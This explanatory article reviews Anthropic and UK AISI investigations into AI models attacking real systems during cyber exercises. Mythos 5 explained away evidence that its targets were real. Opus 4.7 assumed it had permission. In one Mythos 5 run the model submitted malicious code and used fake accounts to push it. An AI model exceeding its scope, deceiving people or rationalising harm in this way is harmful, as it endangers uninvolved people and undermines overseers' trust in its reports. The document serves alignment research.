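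A plain statement had much more effect than the cues. When researchers added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan. In 22 percent of repetitions, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It never stopped without a reminder. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 55 percent when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40 percent when it had taken three.

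The most informative point for the research model was where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped. Researchers edited what it had seen, or inserted a statement into its reasoning, and let it continue for up to ten actions.

| Change to the transcript | How often the research model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details of the company look fictional | 0% |
| Inserted statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
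| Inserted neutral statement | 14% |
| Inserted statement that the situation is real | 100% |

The first row undermines the encouraging conclusion that Anthropic drew in July. The model stopped at this point partly by luck. If each later stretch of ten actions had given it the same independent chance of stopping, the chance that it was still working after 100 actions would have been 57 percent. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

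Researchers changed the instructions to offer a command that ended the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every repetition, the research model then abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### Three readings of the results

An agent that maximises expected utility should stop if

probability that the target is real × harm > gain

The harm is the utility the agent would lose by attacking a real target, and the gain is the utility of continuing the task instead of stopping. If the harm is 20 times the gain, the agent should stop once the probability that the target is real exceeds 5 percent.

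In **wishful belief**, the agent cares about the harm but underestimates its probability because it wants to finish. If this explanation is right, the agent should stop once it is convinced that the target is real. The research model did stop whenever its reasoning stated this, but that result may exaggerate the role of belief, since a language model tends to continue in line with its own text. The effect of the command for ending the task also fits this explanation, because the command made stopping more attractive and so reduced the gain from carrying on. Offering the command before the model starts weighing the evidence would be a more direct test. If wanting to finish distorts how the model reads the evidence, it should then label more of the same outputs as real.

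An agent with **indifference** gives no weight to harm. It would attack a target that it knew to be real, so better evidence should change what it says but not what it does. Mythos 5 behaved this way when it saw stronger cues. But it dropped its original plan when told plainly that the system was live, which an indifferent agent would not have done. An indifferent agent would also have no use for the excuse that its target was not real, yet in later simulations Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the infrastructure and the people it met were real.

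A weak concern about harm explains more than complete indifference does. Suppose an agent with accurate beliefs rates the harm at 1.05 times the gain. It stops only when the probability that the target is real exceeds 1/1.05, or about 95 percent. Such an agent might continue despite strong cues that the target is real, but would stop if told so plainly.

But the identification problem arises here too, because a wishful agent can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose it rates the harm at five times the gain, so it stops when its own probability that the target is real exceeds 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that wishful thinking lowers those odds by a factor of 80 whatever the evidence, as exponential tilting does. The agent then stops when the evidence supports odds of more than 20 to 1, which is again a probability of about 95 percent.

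If the evidence supported a probability of 80 percent, the first agent would say 80 percent and the second would say about 5 percent. Soon after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 said 5 percent, as the second agent would. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, Mythos 5 lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent.

In 56 percent of the cases where Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to certainty that everything was simulated. In 7 percent, it stopped or reduced its activity. The question contained no new evidence about the target. An agent whose choice fails the inequality can either stop or revise one of the three numbers, and Mythos 5 mostly revised the probability. That looks like motivated reasoning, and it suggests that the stated probability followed the action rather than guiding it.

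**Momentum** means that the agent continues a course of action because it is already under way, without weighing the inequality again. It explains the fading effect of reminders better than the other two readings do, because three turns of activity more than halved the reminder's effect without changing the probability, the harm or the gain. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth, and suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. The model may instead give most weight to whatever it read last. Putting three turns of unrelated work after the reminder would help to separate these explanations. Momentum alone cannot explain why a plain statement worked where strong cues in the same position failed.

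The research model therefore seems closest to a wishful believer, because its actions depended heavily on whether it described the target as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 probably combined a biased belief with too little concern about harm, and momentum may have made both worse.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 attacked without needing to believe that its target was fake. When researchers asked during the attack whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89 percent of the time. It also said that it had permission to be there 75 percent of the time.

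When asked to divide its probability among three explanations, the model gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. The model was reckless even by its own estimates, because with the last figure in the inequality, carrying on makes sense only if harming an uninvolved company matters less than four times as much as making progress on the exercise.

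The resampling results support this interpretation. After a record was added showing that the company had existed for years, Opus 4.7 still engaged with the real system in 67 percent of repetitions, compared with 69 percent before. The model did respond when told that it lacked permission. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, with nearly all of those cases involving only reading, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

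Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission may have been convenient. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. When researchers asked who had given permission, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 explained evidence away, whereas Opus 4.7 hardly looked for any, much as some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid the test.

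Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This version resembles Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated outside systems as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning steps. It had tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but the command to do so did not work.

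### Detecting motivated reasoning

A model's statements are poor evidence about whether it is deceiving itself, because a biased model would state its biased conclusion. One way around this is to change who the model is told will read its answer. When researchers told Mythos 5 that operators would not read its answer, it acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Its beliefs about the internet should not depend on the audience, so at least some of its answers probably left out doubts it could have expressed.

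Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes this activity in ordinary words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in the reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. A second tool detected traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps", none of which the model had written, at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

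The autoencoder's descriptions can be false, however, and are easy to over-read. It detected rationalisation in 4 percent of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only describe an answer that gives reasons for continuing. The research model provides a slightly better comparison. In 210 answers it said that it would not attack a real target but then carried on, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten cases are not many, and Anthropic describes all this evidence as weak.

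The percentages are also uncertain because other language models classified most of the outputs, and researchers could check only some of the classifications. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons that apply the same classifier to different conditions than in any single rate. The rise from 11 to 88 percent is such a comparison. The contrast between 79 and 1 percent is less reliable because the first figure comes from answers to a direct question and the second from a classifier applied to free reasoning, but this difference in measurement is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Resampling also biases the results towards bad behaviour, because the restarted model continues from everything the original had already done.

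### The UK investigation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered similar behaviour in July, in its own tests, which deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, although the model had first tried permitted methods.

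Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) examined this run independently in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted it in a simulation from a summary of the model's work so far. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

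A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This instruction worked where 16 pieces of information had not, much as permission mattered more than reality to Opus 4.7. But in Anthropic's experiment, one plain statement about reality was enough to stop the original plan. Position may explain the difference, since that statement was in the latest output and AISI's information was in a summary of earlier work.

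Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

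Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the developer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use them too. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

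Every invalid argument favoured a simulation, which the researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. One-sided errors do suggest motivation rather than random error. But the developer was real, so any model that got the answer wrong would have argued for a simulation. The urn experiments suggest a stronger test, in which researchers give a model mixed evidence and a task it is allowed to finish only if the target is real. Motivated reasoning would then lead the model to argue wrongly that the target is real, while a general habit of expecting simulations would still lead it to argue wrongly for a simulation.

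### Newer models

Both organisations built simulated exercises to compare Mythos 5 with other models. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 and separately counted runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. Järviniemi and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Average bias score (Anthropic) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
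|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | About 4.6 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

The last two columns differ so much partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. The first two rows are more surprising because Opus 4.8 had a slightly worse bias score than Mythos 5 but did much less harm. Biased reasoning alone therefore does not explain the difference between the two models. Recklessness may be part of the explanation. Ability may be too, since practical obstacles were the main reason Opus 4.8 gave for not completing attacks in AISI's exercises.

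Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on all three measures, but the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic partly credits training on tasks that a model cannot legitimately finish, in which the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left most of this training out of Mythos 5, and now considers that a mistake. When it gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more of this training, the average bias score was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The theory of wishful thinking predicts this result, because a model that gains less from finishing at any cost has less reason to misread the evidence. It is also possible that the training simply taught the model to respect limits.

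Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had the opposite effect, by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. Anthropic's records do not clearly support this. Biased reasoning should have become more common if training rewarded it, but mild forms of it fell from 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0 percent late in training.

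AISI's researchers are also less sure that the newer models have improved. In their simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered only 2 percent of the time that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. Opus 5.5, the newest model in the comparison, never attempted delivery, but the researchers cannot tell whether it would be as careful if it did not suspect a test.

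Suspecting a simulation seems to have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of AISI's exercises, and in 89 percent it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. These attacks were still outside the task's scope. But because the convenient belief was correct, these exercises cannot show whether a model would keep that belief when the evidence contradicted it.
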